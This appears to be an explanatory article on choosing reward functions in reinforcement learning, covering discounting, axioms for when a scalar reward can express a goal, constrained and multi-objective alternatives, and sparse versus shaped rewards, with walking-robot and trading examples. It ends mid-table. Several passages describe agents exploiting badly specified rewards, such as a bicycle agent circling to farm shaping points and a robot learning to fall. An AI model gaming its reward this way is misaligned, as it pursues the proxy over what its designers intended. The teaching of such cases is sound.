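# Choosing a reward function: walking robots, trading agents and the gap between reward and intention

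## What a reward signal is and who decides it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct move. After each move it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Atari games, make simulated bodies walk and direct robots around warehouses. A person has to write the reward function, the code that calculates the reward. Introductory lectures describe the reward function for a walking robot or a program that manages investments in half a sentence, and much of the difficulty is in deciding the details they leave out.

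### The loop of agent and environment

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Even a robot's own motors and limbs belong to the environment, because the control program cannot change them at will. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, or the latest prices and a trading program's own holdings. It then picks an action, such as a voltage for each motor or an order to buy. The environment changes, partly because of the action, and the agent receives a new observation together with a reward.

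The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and learning consists of changing the policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. A termination rule sets when the episode stops, for instance when the robot falls or the trading account is empty. Some tasks have no natural end.

A reward concerns a single step, but the agent trains to maximise the sum over many steps, the return. Bacciu, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, gives two reasons for looking past the next reward: an investment may take months to mature, and refuelling a helicopter now may prevent a crash several hours later. Most designers count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

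G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here G is the return, r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step in which it moves forward, nothing for standing still, and −10 for a fall, which ends the episode. One policy lunges forward for three steps and falls on the fourth. With γ at 0.9 its return is

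1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 7.29 = −4.58.

Standing still forever returns 0, so it beats lunging. If γ is 0.5 instead, the same lunge and fall return 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 1.25 = 0.5, so lunging beats standing still. A steady walk would beat both in either case, returning 10 with the original γ and 2 with γ at 0.5. But a robot that has not yet found a steady walk will tend to learn either to stand still or to lunge, depending on γ, which is not a property of the robot.

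### Where the number comes from

The standard diagram of the loop has two arrows from the environment to the agent, one for the observation and one for the reward. Textbooks place the reward in the environment because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it. This is a convention, and it doesn't mean that a sensor could measure the reward as it could measure temperature. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, also includes a diagram in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its situation with a goal. In both arrangements, as Murphy writes, the whole approach "relies on the user to define the reward function".

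A physics simulator outputs positions, velocities and contact forces. A torso 0.3 metres above the floor is one more position. It becomes a bad outcome when somebody writes lines such as these:

```
reward = metres_moved_forward
if torso_height < 0.8:
    reward = reward - 10
    episode_over = True
```

When a share price drops 5 per cent, whoever holds the share loses money, whoever bet against it makes money and nobody else is affected. The stock exchange's price feed doesn't label the drop as good or bad, so an agent that trades on the feed needs code that does.

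Much teaching on the subject takes its examples from *RL Course by David Silver* (Silver, 2015), ten filmed lectures by the computer scientist who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. For a humanoid robot learning to walk, Silver suggests a positive reward for forward motion and a negative one for falling over. For an investment portfolio, he suggests a positive reward for each dollar in the bank. The examples illustrate the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward.

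Other lecturers have reused the list with changes. Bacciu, who credits Silver's course for much of the material, keeps the portfolio as it was but penalises the humanoid for "tripping over". This small change in wording makes it a different task in code, since a robot can trip, catch itself and walk on. Albrecht and Herrmann (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory lecture at the University of Edinburgh, give the reward for chess (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, otherwise 0) but write only "reward?" beside the portfolio and the humanoid. That seems the more honest way to teach it, because the rules of chess define winning, while no rulebook defines a good walk or a well-run portfolio.

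The code above is one fair reading of "forward motion good, falling bad" for the humanoid. Another designer might give 1 point for each step in which the robot stays upright and moves at between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second, and 0 for any other step. A robot that runs at 3 metres per second earns three times as much as one that walks at 1 metre per second under the first reward, but nothing under the second.

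In the portfolio example, the lecture slide's phrase "each dollar in the bank" could mean that the reward is the day's change in cash, or the day's change in the value of everything the agent owns, with shares counted at their market price. Suppose the agent spends $600 on shares, the price stays flat for nine days, and on the tenth day it rises by 10 per cent and the agent sells for $660. There are no fees, and γ is 0.99 per day, so a reward ten days away counts for 0.904 of its face value. The cash reward is −600 on the first day and the equivalent of +597 on the last, a return of about −3. The total-value reward gives a return of 0.904 × 60, or about +54. Doing nothing returns 0 under both. An agent that trains on the cash reward will therefore learn to refuse a trade that makes $60, which is hard to foresee from the slide's wording.

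### The choices that fix the task

The failure in the last example took both the quantity coded as the reward and the choice of discount factor. Five choices determine what an agent is learning to do, and only the first two look like statements about a goal.

| Choice | Walking robot | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the code measures | Distance forward, height of the torso | Cash, or cash plus shares at market price |
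| Weights | Points lost per fall against points gained per metre | Points lost per dollar down against points gained per dollar up |
| Time step | A hundredth or a tenth of a second | A minute or a day |
| Discount factor | How many seconds ahead still count | How many days ahead still count |
| Termination rule | Torso too low, or time up | Account empty, or year over |

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, break the first two rows into an explicit procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, reduces it to a few fundamental objectives, and finds outcome variables that a program can measure and that capture those objectives. In the second step, the designer selects which of those variables become terms in the reward. In the third, the designer finds the weights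 by asking a person which of two courses of events they prefer. The reward is the weighted sum of these terms, and Shi and Knox count it as aligned with the person if it ranks whole runs of the task in the order the person would.

Engineers have to choose the time step and the discount factor, γ, together. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent with γ equal to 1 − 1/T behaves as though it expected to last about T steps. At a tenth of a second per step, a γ of 0.95 covers about 2 seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to a hundredth of a second per step and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to 0.2 seconds, which is less than one stride. Keeping the 2 seconds requires a γ of 0.995. The faster controller also changes the relative weights of the rewards, because a robot that earns 1 point per upright step now collects ten times as many points per second, while the penalty for a fall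 is still 10. For a trading agent that acts once a day, a γ of 0.95 covers about 20 trading days, or roughly a month.

Termination has less obvious effects. Albrecht and Herrmann ask their students to consider an agent that should reach a target and gets a reward of 1 when it is there. Should it get 0 or −1 at all other times, and what is the difference?

With a reward of 0 per step and no discounting, every arrival returns exactly 1, whether it takes 15 steps or 1,500, so the agent has no incentive to hurry. Discounting adds a mild one: in Murphy's figures, with γ at 0.99, arriving after 15 steps returns 0.86 and after 17 steps 0.84. A reward of −1 per step penalizes delay directly. But suppose a fall also ends the episode, with no penalty of its own, and the target is 40 steps away. Walking there gives 39 rewards of −1 and then 1 on arrival, a return of −38 without discounting. Falling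 over on the first step returns −1, so the agent will learn to fall over.

If the task never ended, the 0-and-1 reward and the −1-and-1 reward would rank policies the same way. Doubling the first reward and subtracting 1 gives the second. With discounting, this would double every policy's return and subtract the same constant from it, leaving the ranking unchanged. The two rewards rank policies differently only because some runs end sooner than others.

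One person rarely makes these decisions alone. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes reward design in real applications as joint work between an expert in the field of use and a reinforcement learning practitioner, who must turn the expert's preferences and constraints into a function. It also criticizes the common tendency to treat this work as a secondary concern. The division of labour can go wrong. For example, a fund manager knows which losses clients will tolerate but has probably never thought about γ. The engineer may choose a value of γ because training runs smoothly with it, thereby deciding how far ahead the fund should look.

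### Intention, performance measure and reward

A designer begins with an intention, such as a robot that people would be comfortable walking beside, or savings that grow without a ruinous year. To judge whether a trained agent fulfils that intention, the designer needs a performance measure, such as the distance the robot covers in 20 seconds without falling, or the value of the portfolio after a year of prices not used in training. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step while it learns. It can be the same quantity as the performance measure, but often is not.

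*RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, contains a one-line definition that keeps all of these apart:

R* ∈ argmax over R of S(L(E, R), I)

A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and produces a policy. A score function S, which serves as the performance measure, compares the policy's behaviour with an instruction I, the designer's statement of intention in text or video. The best reward function R* is any one whose policy scores highest. The reward need not resemble the instruction, and because the policy depends on L as well as R, a reward that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another. There may also be more than one best reward function. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour (doubling every reward is the simplest case), though the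 choice among them affects how quickly an agent learns it.

The designer's intention is harder to put into symbols. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a reward function r* that exactly represents the designer's preferences between outcomes. Those preferences are too complex to specify in full, so the agent optimises an approximation, r̂. Such an approximation is usually called a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. A performance measure simple enough to compute is generally a proxy too, so a good score on it does not show that the designer got the intended result.

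The performance measure is still needed to compare reward functions, because it stays the same when the reward changes. Each reward function has its own units. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a robot walking at 1 metre per second collects 0.1 points per step under the first of the two humanoid rewards above and 1 point per step under the second. This tenfold difference is not evidence that either reward is better.

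In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the well-known advice that a reward should tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game.

The advice is right about the danger, but designers cannot always follow it. In 2016 Gautam Reddy and three colleagues trained a simulated glider to climb on rising air, in episodes of two and a half minutes with one decision per second. They first followed the advice, rewarding the glider at the end of each episode for the height it had gained and penalizing it heavily for touching the ground, but the glider did not learn. The best results came from a reward given every second that combined the speed and the acceleration of the rising air around the glider, which is closer to a hint about how to climb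 than to a statement of the goal. Adding extra reward terms to speed up learning is known as shaping. The team still measured performance by height gained, including when they compared discount factors. The glider climbed highest with γ at 0.99, which at one step per second gives weight to roughly the next 100 seconds of flight.

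## Deciding whether one number can express the goal

The team that trained the glider could at least express its goal as a single quantity, height gained. Most goals have several parts, such as speed and safety, or profit and the risk of losing it. Before choosing what a reward should measure, a designer needs to know whether any single number per step could rank the agent's possible behaviours as the designer would.

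### Two claims about reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Silver's lecture illustrated with the humanoid and the portfolio, dates from 2004. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. A scalar is a single number, and the expected total is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

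*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim with a similar name. It proposes that intelligence and the abilities that go with it arise from maximising reward. Its example is a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. To do that in a real forest, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for the winter and mislead its rivals about the hiding places.

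The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed as a reward. "Reward is enough" is about what an agent would learn by pursuing any one reward in a rich enough world. Somebody could accept either claim and reject the other. The second is little help in choosing a reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may depend little on the choice, since a kitchen robot would need to see, grasp and plan whether it maximised cleanliness or its user's healthy eating. If they are right, a robot's skill is no evidence that its designer picked the right reward.

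### The conditions a goal has to meet

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) try to find exactly which goals a reward can express, instead of declaring the hypothesis true or false. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions in a run. Robots slip and prices jump, so one policy can lead to many histories, each with its own probability. Each policy therefore produces a lottery over histories, and the designer has to rank these lotteries. One policy is better than another if the designer prefers its lottery at every time step from some point onwards.

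A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms (the Markov Reward Theorem). In the table, A, B and C are lotteries over histories.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent | The designer can compare a 15-metre walk that brushes a bystander with a 10-metre walk that touches nobody |
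| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Somebody who ranks a brisk walk above a stroll, and a stroll above a shuffle, ranks the brisk walk above the shuffle |
| Independence | Replacing A and B, with the same probability, by the same third lottery C never changes which is better | An investor who prefers bonds to shares still does so if a coin toss might turn either into cash |
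| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Some chance of $200, with nothing otherwise, is worth exactly as much as a sure $100 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting a step t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), whatever the lotteries are | If a day without trades makes the choice between a $100 week and a $10 week matter 10 per cent less, it does the same to every other choice |

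The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s. They proved that a ranking meets all four exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history, such that the lottery with the higher expected u is always preferred. The designer could then reward the agent at each step by the amount that step raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating that amount may require a record of everything that has happened since the start.

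The fifth axiom removes the need for the record. Write t·A for the step t followed by the lottery A, and ~ for indifference. With γ short for γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, the axiom is

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A.

The fractions are probabilities. When γ is 1, both are a half, and the axiom means that if a fair coin decides between two histories and one of them has to start a step late, the designer doesn't mind which one is delayed. When γ is 0.9, the probabilities change to compensate for the designer's weaker preference between the histories after a delay. Suppose A is worth 100, B is worth 10 and the step t adds nothing itself. The left side is worth (90 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9 and the right side (9 + 0.9 × 100)/1.9, and both are about 52.1.

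The reward follows in two lines. Let the empty history ε have utility 0, and define the reward r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Then put a history h in place of A and the empty history in place of B. After multiplying through by 1 + γ(t), the axiom becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a run is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. If the discount factor γ(t) is the same for every step, applying this equation repeatedly gives the usual discounted return. If γ(t) is 0 for some step, such as a fall, nothing after that step counts, as if the episode had ended. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. The theorem also determines the reward up to multiplication by a positive number, so subtracting 1 from the reward at every step can change the goal, as it did for the robot that learned to fall over.

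A goal breaks the fifth axiom when the past changes which future is better. Suppose a robot may take its first step with either foot but must take its second with the other. The second step must then earn more reward if the robot switches feet than if it uses the same foot again. No Markov reward can do this if nothing in the latest step records which foot moved before. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, David Abel and Michael Herrmann give the similar example of "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. Adding the missing information to the reward code's input fixes the problem. A humanoid's joint angles usually show which foot is in front, so the stepping goal would cause no trouble in practice.

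Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a related result from an axiom that is easier to check, memorylessness, under which the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. Together with the first four axioms, it yields two numbers for each step, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. The multiplier may be greater than 1. An undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity, under which an agent can optimise each part of a run separately.

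Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for constructing the reward from the designer's preferences. It sorts short histories from worst to best, then, for each of the others, finds the mixture of the best and the worst that the designer considers equally good. With 20 possible observations and 5 actions, this means ranking about 200 histories of one or two steps. A humanoid's joint angles have far too many combinations for that, so in the two examples here the designer can use the theorem to determine whether a suitable reward exists, but must find that reward some other way.

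### When the goal belongs to the designer

So far, the agent could calculate the reward from its own observations. Bowling and colleagues call goals of this kind subjective. In engineering, the goal usually belongs to a designer, whose observations may differ from the agent's. A laboratory's cameras may track a robot's feet more accurately than its own sensors do, and a fund manager knows which clients are about to withdraw their money. For these objective goals, Bowling and colleagues apply the five axioms to histories of the designer's observations, and the designer sends the reward to the agent as a signal.

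The designer has to decide how to handle the discount factor, γ. The designer could send the agent the reward and the discount separately, but Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount before sending the reward, so the agent only has to add the rewards up. If γ is 0.99, a metre walked on the 101st step then earns 0.37 times as much as a metre walked on the first.

The change of viewpoint also gives the designer more freedom. The reward must depend only on the designer's latest observation, but that observation can include a record of earlier events, so the agent may receive different rewards for steps that look identical to it.

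### "Never fall, and only then go faster"

A cautious designer might rank gaits by safety first and compare speeds only between gaits that are equally safe. Suppose a brisk walk covers 20 metres in a trial, a slow one covers 10, and the worst outcome is a fall at the start. The continuity axiom requires some risk of falling at which the brisk walk is as good as the slow one. But this designer prefers the brisk walk at zero risk and rejects it at any higher risk, even one in a billion. No level of risk makes the two equal, so the ranking breaks the axiom.

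A single reward always implies such a point. If the robot earns 1 point per metre and loses P points for falling, with no discounting, the brisk walk has a higher expected reward than the slow, safe one whenever the probability of falling is below 10/(20 + P). With a penalty of 10, the extra 10 metres justify a risk of up to one in three. A penalty of 1,000 lowers this limit to one in 102 and a penalty of a million lowers it to about one in 100,000, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

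*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalizes this kind of goal with an axiom called Safety First, under which any probability of the unsafe outcome makes a prospect worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough to express the goal. The agent compares the first number, which measures safety, and uses the second only to break ties. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side because the other side is safer, but chooses the high reward when it starts from a point where both sides are equally risky.

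Taken literally, though, the rule poorly describes what most people want from a walking robot. Every gait of a real machine has some chance of ending in a fall, and two gaits will almost never have exactly the same chance, so speed would hardly ever count and the best policy might be to stand still. Anyone who wants the robot to walk accepts some risk of a fall in exchange for some distance, and a finite penalty can express that. If the designer can say what risk they would accept for another 10 metres, continuity doesn't prevent one number from expressing the goal.

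### Mean minus variance

An investor who dislikes uncertainty might score a strategy by its mean profit minus its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. With profit measured in thousands of dollars, a sure profit of 1 has a mean of 1 and no variance, so it scores 1. An even chance of 0 or 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, and the investor takes the sure profit.

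Now suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads, an unrelated deal pays 10 and there is nothing to choose. On tails, the investor gets whichever option they picked.

| | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Half sure 1, half sure 10 | 5.5 | 20.25 | −14.75 |
| Half the gamble, half sure 10 | 6 | 18 | −12 |

The order has reversed, which violates independence. The gamble is still uncertain, but its average is closer to 10, and in the mixture this reduces the variance by more than the gamble's own uncertainty adds. The reversal would also lead the investor to abandon their own plan. Before the coin toss, they plan to gamble if it comes up tails, but once it does, the sure profit has the higher score. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return above a risk-free rate by its standard deviation, also violates independence.

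Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in a smaller example. Chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. With a heavy enough penalty, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first number can't do this. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and point out that adding the first number to the state fixes it. That fix works for the best policy in this example, but no reward can reproduce the way mean minus variance ranks all policies, because even a reward that depends on the whole history has to satisfy independence.

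Dislike of risk does not by itself break independence. Somebody who values each extra dollar less than the one before will turn down many gambles while still maximising an expected utility. The literature appears to disagree on whether a Markov reward can express such an attitude. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. If two rewards, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, put every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then the return from one is the return from the other, rescaled and shifted. So a reward cannot be replaced with another whose return is, for example, the logarithm of the original return.

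The difference lies in the word "conceivable", because most conceivable sequences of balances and trades could never happen. A trading agent can normally see its account balance, so the designer can reward each step with the logarithm of the ratio of the new balance to the old one. Over a run of fixed length with no discounting, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial wealth, which is a standard risk-averse utility. A gain of $10 earns a reward of 0.095 when the balance is $100 and 0.010 when it is $1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that such constructions can work in a particular environment, but object that the designer has to understand that environment in detail and that the reward may not work in another. Their objection is serious in general but weak for an account balance, because the designer knows how gains and losses change it.

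### The wider case against a single number

Skalse and Abate also show that a Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of separate rewards. Suppose one gait scores 10 for speed and 0 for stability, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. A designer who judges a gait by its weaker score prefers the third. But with a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on stability, the third gait always scores 4 while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third. By the same theorem, a Markov reward cannot express the goal of meeting as many targets as possible, or of maximising one quantity while keeping another above a threshold, except in special cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

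They also describe modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do and not only what it does. Their example is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Similarly, a trading fund might be required to always be able to sell everything within a day. An ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment, but the designer would have to work out in advance every state from which return is possible. No single reward can express it across all environments, which matters for a robot that trains in a simulator and then walks on a real floor.

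*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a workshop version of the work by Skalse and Abate, counts these cases as a disproof. Whether they are one depends on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. A weaker requirement is that the reward make the desired policy the best one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to meet this requirement for any fixed deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in the same state. The agent gets +1 whenever it takes that policy's action and −1 whenever it takes another, which makes the policy optimal.

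The reply is correct, and Skalse and Abate accept it. It is of little use to a designer, though, because the designer would have to know the right voltage for every motor in every posture before writing the reward, but finding those voltages is the purpose of training. Skalse and Abate add a practical reason for their stricter standard. In robotics, training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

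Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the first axiom, completeness, instead. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. Completeness allows indifference but not incomparability. Abel and colleagues don't recommend giving up scalar rewards, but they ask designers to know what they are assuming when they write one. For example, a scalar reward that covers both a bystander's comfort and faster delivery sets an exchange rate between them, even if the designer has never settled on one.

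The broadest attack on scalar reward came from Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a response to Silver and colleagues. They argue that animals pursue many objectives at once, including food, water and the avoidance of pain, and that the brain weighs these differently as hunger and thirst change. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, are also sceptical of scalar reward but concede that having several drives does not by itself rule it out. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and if the weights depend on how hungry the animal is, the designer can make hunger part of the state. They think the real difficulty is that many drives require staying within limits, such as a survivable range of body temperature, rather than maximising a quantity.

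Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical argument that doesn't depend on what a scalar can express. Designers are unlikely to get the trade-offs right at the first attempt, and priorities change. An agent trained on one number that combines speed, energy use and safety has no separate record of what each part contributed. It can't adapt quickly to new weights, and nobody can easily tell which trade-off led to a bad decision. For an engineer, this may be the best reason to keep the parts separate.

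### What the alternatives cost

When one number can't express the goal, the designer can add a constraint. A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and a limit on the expected total of another quantity. For a robot, the rule might be to cover as much distance as possible while falling in at most 10 per cent of runs. A rule like this is easy to explain to a client, and many engineers already think this way.

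But such goals can break both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a robot with a steady gait falls in 5 per cent of runs and covers 10 metres on average, while with a fast gait it falls in 15 per cent and covers 20. Only the steady gait is within the limit, so it is better. If a coin toss decides whether the robot walks or stands still, it falls in 2.5 per cent of runs and covers 5 metres on average with the steady gait, and falls in 7.5 per cent and covers 10 with the fast one. Both options are now within the limit, and the fast one is better.

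If the agent picks one of the two gaits at random before each run, it falls in exactly 10 per cent of runs and covers 15 metres on average, which beats the steady gait. An ordinary reward always has at least one best policy that is deterministic, but a constrained goal may have only randomised ones. The designer also has to accept that the limit applies only to the average. On half of its runs, this robot has a 15 per cent chance of falling, which may be too high for somebody walking beside it.

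The designer can also keep a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and give the agent a rule for comparing vectors, such as ranking the objectives in strict order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the best policies under this ranking keep many convenient properties of the scalar case that the best constrained policies lose. The drawback, as with falls, is that any difference in the first objective, however small, outweighs everything in the second. Some algorithms therefore allow each objective a little slack, and the designer has to choose how much.

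A vector reward also lets the designer put off choosing a trade-off. The agent can learn a set of policies for different trade-offs, and a person can pick one and later switch to another without retraining. Vamplew and colleagues favour this arrangement. Somebody still has to choose, though, and the approach takes more computation and needs algorithms that are harder to design and analyse than those for a single reward.

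The remaining option is a reward that depends on the agent's history. In its general form, the reward is the change in the utility of the whole history, and computing it may need unlimited memory. Usually a small part of the history is enough, such as which foot moved last or the highest value a portfolio has reached. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews several ways to organise this memory. A reward machine tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached, so the reward can depend on doing things in the right order. A stock-augmented agent keeps a running total, so it can pursue goals such as keeping the final return within a certain range.

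Every remembered fact multiplies the number of situations the agent has to learn about. If a task has 1,000 situations and the designer adds a running total with 50 levels, there can be up to 50,000. The agent must also see the remembered fact, or the reward will seem to change for no reason. Adding memory fixes only failures of the fifth axiom. It doesn't help when a comparison between two values is missing or when the designer refuses to name a break-even point.

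Abel and Ho explain that designers often stay with an ordinary reward, despite its limits, because it suits dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Much of reinforcement learning depends on these methods, so a designer may prefer a single number that only approximates the goal. Skalse and Abate leave open how bad that approximation could be in the worst case.

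## Rewarding success alone or adding guidance

When one number can express a designer's goal, the simplest reward for it is sparse. The agent gets a score when it succeeds or fails, and 0 at every other step. A dense reward gives the agent something at nearly every step, such as a point for each metre covered.

With a sparse reward, such as 1 for reaching a target and 0 otherwise, an agent can score only by reaching the target, provided the code detects arrival correctly. The designer doesn't need to know the way there. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random. If the route takes 20 correct choices in a row between left and right, random choices complete it about once in a million attempts. Until that happens, every attempt returns 0, and the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another. After its first success, it still has to work out which of its actions led to the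 reward.

### What a sparse reward costs

Rewarding success alone slowed learning in the computer game Dota 2. In the full game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a match takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for each hero. OpenAI (2018) first built an agent for a one-against-one version, with a dense reward for kills and other useful events. When the team based its reward only on whether it won or lost, the agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle of training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating based on match results, which was the level of semi-professional players. The best agent with the dense reward had reached 90.

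*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists every term of the dense reward for the full game. The team wrote this reward from its own knowledge of Dota. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, lost 1 for dying and earned 0.006 for each unit of gold. Before some later adjustments, about 833 gold was worth as much to a hero as winning. A hero also lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because a kill brought gold and experience that were rewarded separately, and the deduction kept the total from getting too high.

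Berner and colleagues also tried rewarding only the result. For this sparse reward they set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99996, which gives a time horizon of about an hour. The comparison run had a horizon of about 180 seconds, which would discount a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its full value. To their surprise, the agent with the sparse reward learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, although it needed far more training than with the dense reward.

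More computing power can make up for much of this. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play an online strategy game in which each player searches a partly hidden map for the other's base. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A random player hardly ever captures a base at the normal distance of 17 steps or more, so the researchers started with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

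In a smaller experiment, Straka and colleagues compared this sparse reward with a shaped one. After 24 hours of training, the agents with the shaped reward led by 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70 per cent of games against the others. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63 per cent of games. They expect it to keep shrinking with more training, but did not run the comparison long enough to find out.

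All of this depends on having plenty of practice. The Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second, but a trading agent has only one history of prices to learn from, and its designer can't get ten times as much data.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Rewards meant to guide an agent can also teach it the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. They report that the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in the University of Toronto lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned points on the part of each circle that led towards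 the goal, and the rest carried no penalty.

The arithmetic is easiest on a straight track. Put the bicycle 5 steps from the goal, where arriving earns 10 points and ends the episode. The designer adds 1 point for each step forward and nothing for a step back, and γ is 0.99. Riding straight to the goal returns 4.9 for the steps and 9.6 for arriving, 14.5 in all. Going one step forward and one step back for ever returns

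1 + 0 + γ² + 0 + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.

Even one step from the goal, where finishing would earn 11 points at once, the agent does better by turning round. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the reward for arriving from 10 to about 49. With γ at 0.999, the reward would have to be about 499.

Designers can be reluctant to make the reward for success very large. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes software for research on a small strategy game, uses a reward of 10 for winning, 1 for each resource the agent harvests and 4 for each combat unit it produces, so three combat units earn more than a victory. The designers knew that an agent could collect more by other means than by winning, but they avoided a very large reward for winning because anecdotal evidence suggested that large reward values make learning worse.

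On the track, subtracting a point for each step back would cut the value of the endless loop from 50 to 0.5. The half point remains because each penalty comes one step after the point it offsets, so it is discounted slightly more.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact correction. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

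F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A move to a more promising state usually earns extra points, and a move back costs points. Over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes: every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and takes the last potential with it. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. In both cases

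new return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the number of steps left, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns an extra 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 points, and stepping back from there loses 0.95. The table gives the return for three behaviors under each reward.

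| Behaviour | 10 for arriving | Plus 1 per step forward | Plus potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
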